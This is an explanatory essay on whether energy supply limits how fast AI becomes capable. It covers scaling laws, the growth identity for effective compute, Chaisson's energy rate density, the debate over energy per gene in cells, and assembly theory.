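# Does energy limit how fast AI systems can become more capable?

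## What it would mean for energy to limit AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on electricity, and they have come to use far more of it as they have become more capable. Physicists, engineers and economists disagree about whether the supply of energy will slow or stop AI's improvement. Data centres, which house the computers behind AI as well as ordinary websites and payment systems, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) converts that to a steady draw of 47 gigawatts, roughly 0.24 per cent of the energy humanity uses. Single projects are growing too, and the largest AI training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts on current trends, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

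People disagree about whether figures like these amount to a limit partly because they mean different things by "limit."

### Energy, power and heat

Energy is what it takes to move, heat or change something. It is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by one metre takes about one joule. Power is the energy that passes through a system per second, and one watt is one joule per second. Writers on complexity often call power "energy throughput". A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of energy.

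Only part of a system's energy can do work, and physicists call that part free energy. Electricity is almost entirely free energy. The warm air that leaves a data centre carries away as many joules as the electricity brought in, but it can do almost no work because it is only a little hotter than its surroundings. Dissipation is the conversion of free energy into heat that can do less work.

A computer dissipates nearly everything it consumes. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, set out the energy balance that explains why:

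$$E_{\text{consumed}} = Q_{\text{heat}} + \Delta U + W_{\text{out}} + \Delta E_{\text{stored}}$$

A computer turns nearly all the energy it draws into heat, whereas a crane uses much of its energy to do work and a battery charger puts most of its energy into storage. A computer's transistors switch by charging and draining tiny stores of electric charge, and the resistance of the circuit turns that energy into heat. The answer it computes leaves as a faint signal, and training an AI model rearranges the contents of memory without noticeably increasing the energy stored there. A chip that draws one kilowatt therefore warms a room as much as a one-kilowatt heater would, and cooling the building takes more power. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy that language models use, reports an industry average of about 1.56 watts drawn by the building for every watt that reaches the computers, and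 under 1.1 at the best sites. Physics also sets a minimum, the Landauer limit, on the heat released by erasing a bit, but present chips release far more.

### Why capability has grown with computation

AI researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets their values by having the model predict a great deal of text and correcting the parameters after each error. Inference is using the finished model, which produces output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

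As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text (Lu, 2026, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*), and inference takes about two per parameter for each token (*Position*). A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 2 × 10¹¹ for each token it later produced. After it had produced 30 trillion tokens, inference would have used as much computation as training (own arithmetic). Popular models pass such a point, which is why *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, finds that the cost of using intelligence increasingly outweighs the cost of creating it.

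Capability has so far grown with computation because larger models trained on more text predict better, and both the size and the text cost operations. Researchers measure the error of prediction as "loss", and over a wide range it follows a power law:

$$L = L_{\min} + K\,C^{-\kappa}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used for training, $L_{\min}$ is the error that no amount of computation removes, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted to experiments. Returns diminish steeply. With the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses for illustration, ten times the computation removes about 14 per cent of the error above $L_{\min}$, and removing half of it takes about 60,000 times the computation (own arithmetic). This pattern has been observed in experiments, but no theorem guarantees that it will continue. Developers have since found that performance also improves when a model uses more computation on a problem before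 answering.

### Ceiling, speed and cost

"Energy limits AI" can mean three things. The ceiling claim is that a given energy supply limits how capable AI can ever become, however long developers wait. The speed claim is that how fast new power becomes available determines how fast AI improves. Many people who speak of AI's energy problem mean only the cost claim, that energy is an expense developers would like to reduce, but more of it would not bring better systems much sooner.

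A fixed power supply alone does not establish the ceiling claim, because energy is power multiplied by time. With equally good chips and methods, a developer with 100 megawatts can complete in ten years a training run that takes a rival with a gigawatt one year. At a given efficiency, fixed power limits the rate of computation. Sharma calculates that humanity's entire present energy supply could support about 2 × 10²⁵ operations per second, roughly 1,800 to 11,000 times his estimate of AI-type computing in 2024. He concludes that physical capacity is not the limiting factor today. That seems right, though no society could give all its energy to computers. With 1 per cent of the supply, the margin would be 18 to 110 times, and it would last four to seven years from 2024 if the power going to AI doubled every year (own arithmetic).

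Deriving a cap on capability from a cap on computation also requires knowing the minimum energy that a given capability needs, which nobody knows. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which proves that human thought is possible at that power, but not that it is impossible with less or that machines will need more. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, argues that the brain's energy needs are a poor guide to those of an AI designed from scratch, because the AI's energy use could depend on handling high-level representations rather than on billions of neural firings.

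Even formal work can easily confuse a limit on how capable an AI system can become with a limit on how fast it can improve. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) derives a "thermodynamic ceiling" from a facility's power, the energy needed to erase a bit, and the most capability that processing one bit could add. This ceiling limits the capability gained per second, so by itself it would allow a system on constant power to keep improving indefinitely.

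The sources disagree outright about speed. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) argues that the constraint on AI's expansion is shifting from chips to power, cooling and the grid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says energy will probably not stop the growth of computation before the end of the decade, because the United States is building enough to support training runs of about 10 gigawatts. However, that would not cover the 16 gigawatts at the top of the report's own range for 2030.

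*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, uses the cost view's way of counting. It projects growth from computation per dollar, dollars invested and better algorithms, with no separate factor for energy. It lists energy among the resources whose supply might not keep up, separately from the limits of fundamental physics.

### When a constraint binds

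An input is a binding constraint if having more of it, with all else fixed, would speed up progress. The idea comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) assign each obstacle in an economy a multiplier, which measures the direct gain from easing that obstacle slightly. The multiplier is zero if the obstacle does not bind. They warn against simply targeting the biggest distortion. For example, a country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from abolishing the tax if its firms lack projects worth investing in.

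The same warning applies to electricity. The size of a developer's power bill does not show whether power is holding it back, since a company that has waited three years for a grid connection may have hardly any bill at all. Whether power is the limit depends on what would happen if the company got more of it.

For inference, *Position* turns this into a formula:

$$\text{tokens per second} = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{operations per token}},\ \frac{\text{power}}{\text{joules per token}}\right) \times \text{utilisation}$$

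Suppose a data centre has enough chips to produce 10,000 tokens per second but only enough power to produce 8,000, and is always fully used. Power limits its output, so adding chips would not increase it. Adding power would increase output until it reached 10,000 tokens per second, when the number of chips would become the limit. Using a fifth less energy per token would raise output as much as adding a quarter more power.

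The test is harder to apply than it looks because the result depends on how chip speed is measured and what period is considered. In a worked example in *Position*, the same Nvidia chips appear to be short of power if the calculation uses their peak speed, but short of computing capacity if it uses the speed they reach in service. The formula also assumes that chips and power are used in fixed proportion. That is reasonable for the next month, but over five years an operator can buy more energy-efficient chips, build a power plant or move to another region. A claim that power is the limit should therefore specify a place and a period, and much of the literature specifies neither.

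### The growth identity

Multiply the power that AI computers draw, in joules per second, by the operations they perform per joule, and the joules cancel. What remains is operations per second. Sharma builds his whole scale on this product. To compare different years one more factor is necessary, because methods improve too. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If this year's method matches an older result with a quarter of the operations, its algorithmic efficiency is 4 relative to the older method. Effective compute is computation multiplied by that number or, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it, the computation one would have needed for the same performance without the better algorithms. Hence:

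$$\text{effective compute per second} = \text{power} \times \text{operations per joule} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Dividing next year's value by this year's gives the growth rule: the yearly growth factors multiply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year power doubles, operations per joule rise by half, and algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year (2 × 1.5 × 2). If power stops growing, effective compute still grows threefold a year. Over five years, that is 243-fold growth, compared with 7,776-fold if power keeps doubling. If operations per joule also stop rising, effective compute only doubles each year, which is 32-fold growth over five years.

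AI progress has come from both more computation and better algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute behind the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold increase in raw computation and a 25-fold improvement in algorithms. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

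The power term in the identity is the power that AI computers draw, not the power the grid could deliver, so the equation holds whatever the bottleneck is. If chips are scarce, fewer machines are plugged in, and the power term grows slowly even when the grid has power to spare. "Three times instead of six" therefore describes energy's effect on AI only where power passes the test for a binding constraint.

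The figure for operations per joule must also be the one achieved in use. Sharma uses 10¹² for 2026, well below what manufacturers advertise. *Position* collects measurements for a model of about 65 billion parameters, which used 3.5 joules per token. That works out to less than a twentieth of Sharma's figure (own arithmetic), because a chip that serves only a few requests at once spends much of its energy fetching parameters from memory.

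### What the identity leaves out

Capability is not proportional to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in the best systems' capabilities. Under the power law above, and for training runs of equal length, sixfold yearly growth in effective compute removes about 11 per cent of the avoidable loss each year, and threefold growth removes about 7 per cent (own arithmetic). On that measure, halving the growth factor slows progress by somewhat less than half. But loss is only a stand-in for capability, and a small fall in it may bring a useful new skill or no noticeable change. Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness, since its value depends on the performance measure used.

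The factors also influence one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows the saving from a better method to vary with the size of the training run. If a method saves more in large runs than in small ones, a halt in power growth would slow measured algorithmic progress too, and the 3 in the example would be too high. Efficiency affects power use as well. *Photons = Tokens* reports that when tokens became cheaper, people found so many new uses for them that total energy consumption rose.

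It can also be unclear whether to credit an efficiency gain to hardware or to method. Going by the manufacturer's peak figures in Sharma's paper, a chip can perform about ten times as many operations per joule on four-bit numbers as on sixteen-bit ones. Analysts can count a switch to the shorter format as better hardware or as a better method, but counting it as both would count the same gain twice. Lu splits efficiency into parts for silicon, number formats, model design and systems, but calls the split only heuristic because the parts "interact strongly in practice".

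### Who holds which position

The broadest argument, made by some writers, is that AI can become more complex only as fast as its energy flow grows. They infer this from the work of the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who proposed power per unit of mass, which he calls energy rate density, as a measure of complexity in everything from stars to societies. Assembly theory, developed by the chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker, instead measures an object's complexity by the fewest joining steps needed to make it. *The Physics of Causation* (Cronin and Walker, 2026) puts selection at the centre of its explanation, and a few writers draw conclusions about AI from that.

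Other positions concern a single factor of the identity. Physicists who follow Rolf Landauer ask how little energy an operation can take in principle, while some hardware researchers believe that chips are already near the practical limit of efficiency. People who plan data centres and grids argue over how quickly power can grow, and those who focus on budgets reply that electricity is a small enough part of the cost of AI that developers can pay what is needed to get it. Researchers who study AI that improves AI focus on the algorithmic factor and ask whether software could keep improving itself on a fixed power supply.

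## The view that energy flow governs how complex a system can become

The broadest argument for an energy limit on AI starts from a pattern in nature. Stars, cells, animals and cities stay ordered only while usable energy flows through them, and the more complex ones tend to have more energy flowing through them for their size. Supporters expect the same link to limit AI, even if it learns to improve itself, though the scientists they draw on mostly claimed less than that.

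### Lotka, Morowitz and Prigogine

The nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann remarked that living things compete above all for available energy. The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka built a theory of evolution on this remark. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), he reasoned that organisms good at capturing energy multiply at the expense of the rest. If some energy is still unused, they can also increase the total flow through living nature, either by adding to the mass of living things or by making the same mass turn over faster. He gave the example of American farmland, which then fed about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested them twice a year, the same standing crop would feed twice as many people, and twice as much energy would flow through people and crops together. He concluded that natural selection "tends to make the energy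 flux through the system a maximum", within the system's constraints.

Lotka cautioned that it does not follow that evolution maximises the energy flow, because selection can act only on the types that variation happens to produce. He thought suitable types would probably appear sooner or later, but he could not prove it, and he admitted that the phrase about constraints still needed working out. He also noted that the most economical organism wins when the energy supply is fixed. If the supply can grow, economy still helps, but the contest is eventually between equally economical groups, and the group better at finding new energy wins.

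*What did Lotka really say?*, a critical reassessment of Lotka's principle, stresses that he always meant free energy, not energy in general. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, argues that the principle must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Physics does guarantee that an organism without available energy dies, but the claim that energy flow tends toward a maximum also needs Lotka's biological assumption about variation. Lotka's argument also doesn't require the organisms that selection favors to be complex, since a great deal of energy could flow through a pond full of fast-growing algae.

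Later writers connected energy flow with order more directly. *Thermoeconomics*, a critical survey of energy-based theories of evolution, recounts that in the 1940s the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described living things as "extracting order" from their surroundings. In *Energy Flow in Biology* (1968), the biophysicist Harold Morowitz argued more generally that energy flowing from a source to a sink organises the system in between and, in a steady state, drives at least one cycle of matter. In the carbon cycle, for example, plants use sunlight to build sugar from carbon dioxide. When organisms burn the sugar, the carbon dioxide returns to the air and the energy leaves as heat.

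Ilya Prigogine, a chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, studied what he called dissipative structures, which exist only because energy passes through them. If you heat a thin layer of oil gently from below, the heat moves upwards by conduction. Past a critical temperature difference, the oil forms a regular pattern of rolling cells, which disappears when the heating stops. Prigogine's work explains how such order can arise and persist without breaking the second law of thermodynamics, because dissipating energy produces enough entropy to offset the order. It does not imply that more energy brings more order, since the cells break up into turbulence if you heat the oil much harder.

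### Energy rate density

Chaisson tried to put a number on the connection. Total energy flow would not do, because a star passes vastly more energy than an amoeba and is surely simpler. Chaisson (2010), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, therefore divides by mass:

$$\Phi_m = \frac{\text{free energy passing through the system per second}}{\text{mass of the system}}$$

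He works in ergs per second per gram, 10,000 of which equal one watt per kilogram. The Sun emits about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, which gives 2 ergs per second per gram, or 0.0002 watts per kilogram. The Sun is bright because it is enormous, but it gives off far less energy per kilogram than a frog does.

The table converts some of his values from that paper and its sequel, *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric* (Chaisson, 2011).

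| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, on average | 0.09 |
| Star of ten solar masses, fusing oxygen | 0.4 |
| Frogs and toads | 0.4 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Maize and sugarcane | 2.25 |
| Birds | 9 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Fifth-generation fighter jet | 8,200 |

Energy rate density rises faster and faster over 14 billion years when plotted against the date each kind of system first appeared. Human history shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Chaisson puts hunter-gatherers at 4 watts per kilogram, early farmers at 10 and today's Americans at about 200. He infers that energy rate density measures complexity and may also help drive evolution.

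Chaisson writes that energy flow is "a necessary, but not necessarily sufficient, condition" for the growth of ordered systems, much as plants need water and carbon dioxide as well as light. He thinks every system has a suitable range of energy flow, with too little failing to sustain it and too much destroying it. He finds no law of maximum power in his data and rejects Lotka's view on this point. He also offers no formula for how much a given increase in energy flow will raise complexity.

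The table also gives a massive star late in its life the same value as a frog, and a field of maize a slightly higher value than a human body. Chaisson accepts that there are outliers and overlaps, but replies that nobody could study nature on this scale if they had to justify every exception. That is a fair defence of a broad trend, but it doesn't justify treating the trend as a limit, because a single exception would disprove a limit.

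The values also depend on which mass is counted. Chaisson includes the metal in a car's mass, but for human society he counts only human bodies, not buildings, roads or cars, arguing that the flow of energy through people is what matters. Dividing 18 terawatts by the body mass of seven billion people gives about 50 watts per kilogram. If each person's share of buildings, roads and machines came to ten tonnes, including it would lower society's value to about 0.26 watts per kilogram, less than a frog's (own arithmetic).

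### Brains, laptops and AI servers

Chaisson also calculated power per kilogram for computers, mostly ones he had used himself. ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, drew 50 kilowatts, or 6.4 watts per kilogram. UNIVAC, a decade later, drew 9.5 watts per kilogram. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s drew 32, a desktop computer of 1990 drew 20, and a laptop of about 2010 drew 28. Each transistor came to need less power, but engineers packed them so tightly that power per kilogram rose.

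In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, a chapter on whether machines will overtake people, Chaisson (2012) suggests that this rise may be the underlying reason for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His own numbers are evidence against this. The transistor count grew roughly a hundred-thousandfold between the Intel 8080 chip of the 1970s and the best chips of about 2010, while energy rate density fell slightly between the Cray-1 and the laptop. He also says that the laptop nearly equals early supercomputers in capability and speed. The laptop uses 60 watts, whereas just one of the Cray's several cabinets drew about 22,000. The same capability therefore came to need less than a three-hundredth of the power (own arithmetic), an improvement that neither total power nor energy rate density measures.

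A human brain that uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms has an energy rate density of about 14 watts per kilogram, close to Chaisson's figure of 15. Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight AI chips of a type launched in 2022, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and weighs about 130 kilograms, according to the company's specifications. That is about 78 watts per kilogram, more than five times the brain's figure. Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that holds 72 newer chips, draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.36 tonnes, or about 88 watts per kilogram. The newer machine performs more than twice as many eight-bit operations per second per kilogram, based on the company's peak figures, but its energy rate density is only about an eighth higher (own arithmetic throughout).

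The result also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. One version of the H100 chip comes on a card that draws 350 watts and weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so the card alone scores about 290 watts per kilogram. Chaisson came to think that rating single chips was futile, because a chip, like a lone neuron, does nothing by itself. That is sensible, but one then has to decide whether the system ends at the server, the building or the power station.

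The measure cannot rank the brain and the server by capability, because it depends only on power and mass, and software has no mass. A server running an excellent language model at full power scores the same as one processing random numbers at full power. A hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts and weighs half a kilogram scores 3,000 watts per kilogram, some 200 times as much as a human brain. The measure also barely distinguishes between mammals' brains. Chaisson puts a mouse's brain at about 10 watts per kilogram and a human's at about 15, and notes that the figure stays roughly constant across a thousandfold range of mammalian brain sizes.

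Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, made a similar complaint in a comment printed with Chaisson's chapter. He called energy rate density the best attempt he had seen to quantify complexity, but thought nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin, or that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. (The chapter's figures for the bicycle and the violin actually differ by a factor of four, which is hardly more convincing.)

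The hair dryer's lack of intelligence would probably not trouble Chaisson much, because he describes his quantity as a measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence". He says that his figures for computers do not mean that machines are smarter than people. But using this measure to argue that AI's capability is limited requires a link between complexity and intelligence, which Chaisson declines to make. He also declines to forecast whether machines will overwhelm people, merge with them or coexist with them, because he considers his data too unreliable.

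### Energy per gene

Comparing cells gives a better test than comparing galaxies with laptops, because biologists can measure a cell's gene count and energy use separately. Prokaryotes, the group that includes bacteria, have small genomes and simple interiors. Animals, plants, fungi and amoebas consist of eukaryotic cells, which are usually much larger and have a nucleus and mitochondria. Mitochondria are small bodies descended from bacteria that began living inside another cell. They make most of a eukaryotic cell's ATP, the molecule cells use for energy.

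In *The energetics of genome complexity* (2010), the biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin argued that prokaryotes stayed simple because they lacked the energy to support more genes. They collected measured metabolic rates and divided each cell's power by its number of genes. Bacteria use more power per gram, about 0.19 watts against 0.06 for single-celled eukaryotes. But the eukaryotes are so much larger that an average one uses nearly 5,000 times as much power as an average bacterium.

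In their account, a bacterium cannot catch up just by growing, because it makes its ATP at its outer membrane. A bacterium ten times as large in every dimension has a hundred times the surface but a thousand times the volume to power. It also needs genes close to the membrane to control the machinery there, so giant bacteria carry thousands of copies of their whole genome. Lane's follow-up, *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, compares the giant bacterium *Epulopiscium* with an amoeba. If each has 100 billion letters of DNA and needs 26,000 local copies of the controlling genes, the bacterium has to copy its whole genome of 3.8 million letters each time, which takes up nearly 99 per cent of its DNA. The amoeba's mitochondria have kept only about 30,000 letters each, so the copies take up less than 1 per cent and the rest is free to evolve (own arithmetic from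 Lane's figures). Lane and Martin concluded that mitochondria allowed a 200,000-fold expansion in the number of genes a cell could express.

Michael Lynch and Georgi Marinov disputed the conclusion by calculating how much energy genes use. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene* (2015), they compared the ATP a cell spends on copying a gene, reading it and making its proteins with all the ATP the cell spends in its lifetime. As an invented example, suppose a gene uses 1,000 units of energy in a small cell that spends a million over its lifetime, or 0.1 per cent of the total. A gene that uses ten times as much in a large cell that spends a billion takes up only 0.001 per cent. Lynch and Marinov found that a gene's share does shrink as real cells get larger, among bacteria as well as among eukaryotes, so a cell can support extra genes simply by being larger.

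They had another explanation for large genomes. Natural selection can remove a slightly harmful gene only if the harm is large enough to outweigh the effects of chance, which are stronger in small populations. Bacterial populations are mostly so large that selection removes even slightly harmful genes, whereas many eukaryotes live in populations small enough for unneeded DNA to build up.

In their second paper, *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017), Lynch and Marinov looked for the energy boost. If mitochondria had transformed the cell's energy supply, the energy needed to build and maintain cells should jump at the boundary between prokaryotes and eukaryotes. They found no such jump, and eukaryotes did not have dramatically more ATP-making membrane than would fit on the outside of the cell.

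The argument since then has been bad-tempered. *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (Gerlitz and colleagues, 2018) checked 80 of the 246 values that the 2017 paper took from the literature and reported that more than half differed from the cited source or did not appear there. Only seven points remained on the plot after this inspection. *Response to Martin and colleagues* (Lynch and Marinov, 2018) replied that the data had already been dealt with and that the conclusions had not changed.

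This dispute is partly about what to measure. Lane and Martin say that power per gene describes the energy available to each gene, so adding up the energy that genes use cannot refute their argument. But *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* (2020) points out that they had originally described power per gene as the energy used to express a gene. The 2020 study repeated their comparison of prokaryotes and eukaryotes with a larger dataset, accounting for cell size and how closely the species are related. It found a smaller energy gap than Lane and Martin had reported, and power per gene did little to explain the divide between the two groups.

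The view still has defenders. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* (2025) describes energy as the motor of all evolution. Martin (2026), in *Demand-only energetics at 120 ATP per glucose*, compares Lynch's estimates of cells' energy requirements with laboratory measurements. He calculates that the bacterium *E. coli* would have to make about 120 ATP from each molecule of glucose to meet those requirements, which he calls thermodynamically impossible. This is a serious objection to the absolute figures, but it has less force against the claim about proportions, because an error that inflated the figures for genes and whole cells by the same factor would leave each gene's share unchanged.

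The dispute is still open, though the sceptics seem to have the stronger case on whether energy per gene explains the divide. If Lane and Martin are right, eukaryotes owe their complexity to a new internal arrangement that let them use energy differently, even though they use less of it per gram. Bacteria would score 190 watts per kilogram on Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, and single-celled eukaryotes only 60, so the measure would rank the two in the opposite order from the best biological case for an energy limit on complexity. The new arrangement would also have removed a limit on complexity without determining how fast complexity grew. Eukaryotes have on average about 500 times as much DNA as prokaryotes but only four times as many genes, according to *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*. This is far short of the 200,000-fold expansion that the extra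 energy supposedly allowed.

### Why a need for energy does not set the pace

The argument about AI starts from the claim that complex systems need energy flow and concludes that their complexity grows only as fast as the flow does. A car's engine seizes without oil, but a second can of oil does not make the car go faster. Similarly, the fact that AI stops when the power fails does not show that more energy would speed up its progress. That again depends on whether energy is the binding constraint.

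Chaisson's curve cannot be used to answer this question either, because it compares different kinds of systems. Similarly, the fact that rich countries use more electricity per person than poor ones does not show how much a poor country would gain from a new power station. Within a single kind of system, differences in energy rate density often have little to do with complexity. Chaisson reports that body mass alone accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation among birds. Among mammals, energy rate density is roughly proportional to mass to the power of −0.2, so an animal about the size of a mouse, with a hundred-thousandth of an elephant's mass, has about ten times the elephant's energy rate density (own arithmetic).

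A little algebra shows what the argument leaves out. Let $K$ be a system's complexity, measured in some way that does not involve energy, such as the number of genes in a cell or the assembly index of a molecule. Let $\eta$ be the complexity that the system achieves per unit of energy flow. Then

$$K = \eta\,\Phi_m, \qquad \text{growth rate of } K = \text{growth rate of } \eta + \text{growth rate of } \Phi_m$$

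Complexity grows in proportion to energy flow only if $\eta$ stays constant. If $\eta$ rises, complexity can grow even when the flow is steady. For AI, $\eta$ would include hardware and algorithmic efficiency, and both have been rising. Defining complexity as energy rate density fixes $\eta$ at one, so complexity cannot grow faster than the flow by definition, but this definition doesn't limit what a machine can do.

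Defenders can fairly reply to the point about efficiency that efficient systems rarely stay at constant energy flow. The computers Chaisson discusses used less power per transistor with each generation, and engineers used the savings to run more transistors. Lotka's contest between equally economical groups suggests why. Two AI developers with the same chips and algorithms differ mainly in how much computing they can run, and if both already have all the chips they want, the one with more electricity has the advantage. This explains why energy use and capability have risen together, and gives a reason to expect developers to compete for power. But the argument only covers competition between equally efficient developers, and gives no limit on how capable they can all become by improving $\eta$.

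Modis offers a different defence, reading the curves for human societies and for machines as the early parts of S-shaped curves that have begun to flatten. He expects the growth of complexity to slow too. Chaisson also sees some flattening but does not base a forecast on it. Modis's forecast would apply to AI only if energy rate density tracked capability, and the comparison of the Cray-1 with the laptop shows that the two can diverge widely.

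The best way to repair the argument is to say that $\eta$ cannot rise forever. If every useful step in a computation requires some minimum energy, then a system that has reached the minimum can take more steps per second only by drawing more power. That is correct, and it makes the work of later physicists such as Jeremy England, who derived a lower bound on the heat released when something copies itself, more relevant to this question than Chaisson's curve. But even at that minimum, constant power would limit only the system's speed.

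## What assembly theory says about the growth of complexity

To find out whether complexity can grow faster than energy flow, you need a measure of complexity that, unlike energy rate density, isn't defined in terms of energy. Assembly theory offers a candidate based on the number of steps needed to build an object and the number of copies that exist. In assembly theory, the limits on complexity come from selection and memory.

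### Counting steps and copies

An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the word "abracadabra". You can join "a" and "b", then add one letter at a time until you have "abracad". That takes six steps and makes "abra" along the way. The seventh step reuses "abra" by adding it to the end, so the index is 7. Adding every letter separately would take ten steps.

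For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. *Metrology of Complexity* (Walker, 2026) gives an assembly index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both amino acids, and 21 for ATP. Taxol, a cancer drug found naturally in the bark of the Pacific yew, has an index of 23.

Copy number is the number of identical copies present. One complicated molecule might have formed by chance, but many identical ones suggest that something keeps making them. Assembly theorists call this selection, by which they mean any process that narrows what could form to what persists, including Darwin's natural selection.

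Chemists can estimate a molecule's assembly index without knowing its structure. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and records the pieces, and molecules with a higher index tend to break into more kinds of pieces. Siebert and colleagues describe an experiment on biological material, meteorites, simple chemical mixtures and samples whose origin the experimenters did not know. The experiment could detect a molecule only if more than 10,000 copies were present. Only samples that came from life or technology contained detectable molecules with an index above 15.

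### The assembly equation

Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, combined the two quantities into a single number for a whole sample:

$$A=\frac{(n_1-1)\,e^{a_1}+(n_2-1)\,e^{a_2}+\cdots+(n_N-1)\,e^{a_N}}{N_T}$$

Here $a_i$ is the assembly index of the $i$-th kind of object, $n_i$ is its copy number, $N$ is the number of kinds and $N_T$ is the total number of objects. An object that exists only once adds nothing to $A$. In an invented sample of 1,000 molecules, 100 are identical with an index of 10 and the rest are all different, so $A$ is $e^{10} \times 99/1000$, or about 2,200. If 200 were identical, $A$ would roughly double. Raising the index of the identical molecules from 10 to 11 would multiply $A$ by about 2.7.

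Cronin and Walker use a slightly different version, which multiplies by a constant $\Omega$ and counts only the kinds of object that exist in more than one copy:

$$A=\frac{\Omega}{N_T}\left(n_1e^{a_1}+n_2e^{a_2}+\cdots\right)$$

The exponential in assembly theory comes from imagining that each object has a history of "virtual" copies, whose number grew by a fraction $1/P$ in each of $aP$ moments. $P$ is the number of possibilities from which selection picks. As $P$ increases without limit, the total growth factor, $(1+1/P)^{aP}$, approaches $e^a$, as with continuously compounded interest. The exponential therefore follows from an assumption about how to count an object's past, not from measured rates at which molecules form.

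The constant $\Omega$ has units of kilojoules per mole (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), but unless someone measures it, assembly values can't be used to estimate energy. Cronin and Walker set $\Omega$ to 1 when they work through the making of a mole of Taxol from carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen dioxide, and they get an assembly of 1.75 × 10⁸. If that figure were read as kilojoules per mole, it would be about 7,000 times the heat released by burning the Taxol (own estimate from standard heats of formation).

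Cronin and Walker also compare two molecules made of the same atoms, C₁₁H₂₄. The one with an assembly index of 5 has a heat of formation of −255.7 kilojoules per mole, and the one with an index of 4 has −179.4. By the usual convention, this means the molecule that takes an extra step to build contains about 76 kilojoules per mole less energy. Cronin and Walker call its heat of formation higher, which is true only if you ignore the minus sign. One pair of molecules also can't establish how many joules correspond to a step.

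### Discovery and production

Sharma and colleagues also modelled how new kinds of objects appear:

$$\frac{dN_{a+1}}{dt} = k_d\,(N_a)^{\alpha}$$

$N_a$ is the number of different objects with index $a$, and $k_d$ sets the rate at which they combine into new ones. The exponent $\alpha$ describes selection. Everything made so far is equally available for reuse when $\alpha$ is 1, but only some of it is when $\alpha$ is lower. With 1,000 different objects with index $a$, new ones appear at a rate of $1{,}000\,k_d$ if $\alpha$ is 1, but only about $32\,k_d$ if it is 0.5.

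Selection slows discovery but allows greater depth, which Sharma and colleagues illustrated by simulating chains built from a single kind of unit. One version of the program joined two chains picked at random, while the other always joined the newest chain to a random one. They ran each version 25 times, for up to 10,000 steps. The version that favoured the newest chain explored a smaller share of the possibilities but reached a higher assembly index. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they put the selection in by hand, so the simulation illustrates the effects of selection but not its origin.

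Making copies of a known object has its own rate, $k_p$. If discovery is much faster than production, the available matter forms a huge variety of molecules with very few copies of each. Chemists see this in the formose reaction, which turns formaldehyde into sugars and, if unconstrained, into tar. If production is much faster than discovery, the matter goes into many copies of simple objects. Complex objects build up in large numbers only when the two rates are similar and selection operates.

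In the model, the scarce resource is matter and neither rate depends on power. Energy could affect both rates, but that would be an addition to the model. If doubling the power doubled both rates, their ratio would stay the same and the system would go through the same history in half the time. More power would then make complexity grow faster without changing how complex the system could become.

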